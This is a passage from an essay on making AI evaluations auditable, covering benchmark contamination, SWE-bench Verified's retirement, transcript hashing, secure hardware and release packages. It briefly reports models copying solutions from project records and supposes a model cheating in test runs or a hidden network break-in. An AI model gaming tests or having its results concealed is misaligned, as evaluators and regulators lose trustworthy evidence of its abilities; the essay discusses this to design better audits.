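METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, increasing the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed others that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy loopholes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's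 researchers scored them and found none useful. Scoring code reveals little about a task like that, so outsiders would need the designs and the researchers' reasons for rejecting them to check the result.

### One model with and without the public tasks

METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks and asked developers not to train on them. To check whether publication had distorted its results, METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

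METR suspects that the drop, which looks like a sign of contamination, mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move a horizon. Almost all of the model's advantage on public tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research problems. On the four that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had not fully mastered, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. These problems involve optimising something, and the model also did well on others of that kind. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench.

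All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so leaving them out removes not only tasks that the model might have seen but also a whole type of work that it may be good at. The comparison therefore can't show which of these explains the result. METR could find out by writing new private problems of the same type. Evaluators who plan to publish part of a test can avoid this difficulty by choosing that part at random.

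### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI coding. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the problems. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

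One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the full set of 500. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the instructions left out.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one case, its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes, and the hidden tests required that detail. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check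 the strongest cases for leaks.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct work, and others accepted incomplete work. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

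OpenAI advises test builders to put passwords on published files and to write more tests privately. It also recommends canary strings, which are distinctive sequences of characters that mark a file so that developers can filter it out of training data. These precautions help prevent accidental training on the test, but a developer can ignore a canary string.

Publishing SWE-bench Verified spoiled it as a test but also made its faults easier to find. A private test with the same grading errors might have stayed in use for years. OpenAI published only part of its audit. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not release its verdict on each task, so other testers cannot simply exclude the tasks it found broken.

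### Letting some people see the files

An independent body can publish example tasks and still keep a held-out test set. It writes more tasks than it needs, publishes a random sample and tests each new model on both the public and private tasks. A much higher score on the public tasks would suggest contamination. Private tasks can still leak, because testing a model through the developer's own service sends every question to the developer's computers. The body therefore needs the developer to agree not to keep the questions, and it needs a supply of new tasks. METR already requires outside companies that host open models to keep no data from its private tasks.

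Some evaluation files are too hazardous to publish but still need checking. Many statistical agencies let approved researchers analyse confidential tax and census records under supervision. A public body could do something similar for AI evaluations by accrediting reviewers, letting them read the tasks and transcripts on a secure computer, and checking their notes before they take them away. The body could misuse accreditation to keep out critics, so it should publish its criteria and the number of applicants it rejects, and allow appeals.

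Auditors can save time by reading a random sample of transcripts. If a model cheated in 15 of 300 runs, an auditor who reads 60 transcripts has a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the 15. But if the model broke into a network once and the developer hid it, the same sample has only a 20% chance of including that run. An auditor checking a claim that the model never succeeded should therefore also use software to search all 300 transcripts.

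### A worked example of a hash

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the transcripts. A hash function computes a short code from a file, the same kind of digital fingerprint that can date a preregistered plan. If the file changes, the code changes completely. With SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" produces a code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces one that begins 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

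Harrow, the invented company, could use hashes for its 300 hacking runs as follows:

1. When the last run ends, and before anyone scores the results, Harrow adds a long random number to each transcript and calculates a code for each file.
2. It puts the 300 codes in a list, hashes the list and publishes the resulting code on a public register the same day.
3. An auditor then draws 60 run numbers by lot.
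4. Harrow gives the auditor the list and the 60 chosen files. The auditor recalculates their codes and the code for the whole list, and checks that everything matches.

The random numbers stop outsiders from guessing what is in a file. If Harrow hashed only a score with two decimal places, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

A match proves that the 60 files existed in exactly this form on the day Harrow published the code. The code also commits Harrow to the other 240 files, which it can keep private but can no longer change without detection.

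The match does not prove that the files are accurate records, since Harrow could have edited them before hashing. It also does not prove that Harrow ran the test only 300 times. The company could have run it 600 times, published codes for two sets of 300 under different names and later revealed only the better set. To prevent this, an outside evaluator should control the runs and enter each test in the register before it starts, and the register's rules should require a result for every entry.

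### Tests in secure hardware

A developer may not want to share its model with an evaluator, who may not want to share the test questions either. Some processors can keep both private by running the test in a protected part of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The two sides first agree on the testing program. The processor then produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded, and each side checks the statement before sending its encrypted files. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

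If the program also hashes the model, a regulator can later check whether the company released the same version. But the hardware will run a bad test as readily as a good one, and it may hide the transcripts that would reveal cheating, so the agreement should let an auditor read a sample of them. The protection can also fail. In 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from processors of this kind by attaching inexpensive equipment to a computer's memory. A lab that owns the computer could try the same thing, so the machine should be kept on premises that neither side controls.

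### Making open files usable

Files are little use if readers cannot tell how the test was run. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers on how fully they described details such as settings, costs and failures. Eight papers on tests of AI agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older kinds of benchmark. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and only once, so the exact averages are uncertain.

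*Evaluation Cards* tries to solve the problem by gathering what others have already published, because evaluators seldom fill in new forms. It combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and information about models, and then gives readers four signals:

- **Reproducibility** shows whether the report gives the settings needed to repeat the test.
- **Completeness** shows how much of the expected documentation exists.
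- **Provenance** shows whether the developer or somebody else reported the score.
- **Comparability** shows whether different reports used different set-ups or reached different scores.

Each score also links to the exact part of the benchmark that produced it. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can learn that the score comes from a subset called MATH-500.

The system covers more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, which is a good reason to publish the settings, although the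 cards will not include bad runs that nobody reported.

Ganhotra proposes a stricter rule for published rankings, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. The rule would also cover companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test and, according to Ganhotra, disclosed nothing about its contents. A leaderboard's operators could refuse to list scores without these details, but nobody can easily impose the rule on a company's own launch announcement.

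### Hostile critics and the case against transparency

Opening the files gives hostile critics more material, and one could present the strangest of 300 transcripts as typical. In 2005 Phil Jones of the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit asked a critic why he should share data with someone whose aim was to find something wrong with it. His frustration is understandable, since answering such requests takes time away from research. But people who want to find mistakes are often the only ones willing to look for them unpaid, and the unit's refusals later counted against it.

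A commenter at Transformer argued that METR's graph was so unreliable that nobody should change their mind because of it, and that the limited information about METR's data made the problems hard to assess. More data would have helped other readers judge this argument, even if it didn't persuade the commenter.

The philosopher Stephen John argued in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that transparency can lower justified trust. In his view, many people have a mistaken picture of how good science works, so if openness shows them what scientists really do, they may take normal practice for misconduct and stop trusting sound research. Climategate fits this argument, since many people took informal remarks about a graph as evidence of a conspiracy.

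AI evaluations can be misunderstood in the same way. METR says it often has to restart runs because its software breaks or a task needs fixing. Someone who saw only a list of restarted runs might suspect METR of repeating the test until it got the result it wanted.

John's argument applies only when the hidden work is sound, and outsiders cannot know that until somebody checks it. Secrecy also hid the false medical histories in Wakefield's vaccine paper. John's argument is therefore better as a warning about how to present evidence to non-experts than as a reason to keep it from specialists. An evaluator can state in advance when it will restart a run, publish how many runs it restarted and let an auditor inspect them. Many people may tolerate visible mistakes, as the German survey of failed replications suggested.

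### Minimum release packages

An ordinary evaluation, such as a coding test, can be mostly public, but a weapons test needs more private checking. In both cases the evaluator should list what it has withheld and say whether its conclusions depend on that material, as METR did in its November assessment of Anthropic.

| Item | Ordinary evaluation | Sensitive evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered plan | Publish in full | Publish without hazardous details; an independent body holds the full version |
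| Tasks | Publish a random fifth and keep the rest private | Publish harmless examples; accredited reviewers read the full set |
| Scoring code | Publish the code for the public tasks; an auditor checks the rest | Accredited reviewers read and test it |
| Transcripts | Publish those for the public tasks, without personal data; an auditor samples the rest | Publish a hash of the full set on the day testing ends; an auditor searches all of them and reads a random sample and every apparent success |
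| Scores | Publish every run, with the model version, settings and date | Publish every run under a code number, or only totals and margins of error if the detail would help an attacker |
| Analysis code | Publish | Publish |
| Corrections log | Publish | Publish, but delay details of any security hole until someone has fixed it |
| Withheld material | List it and give reasons | List it and give reasons; a reviewer who has read it states whether the conclusions hold |
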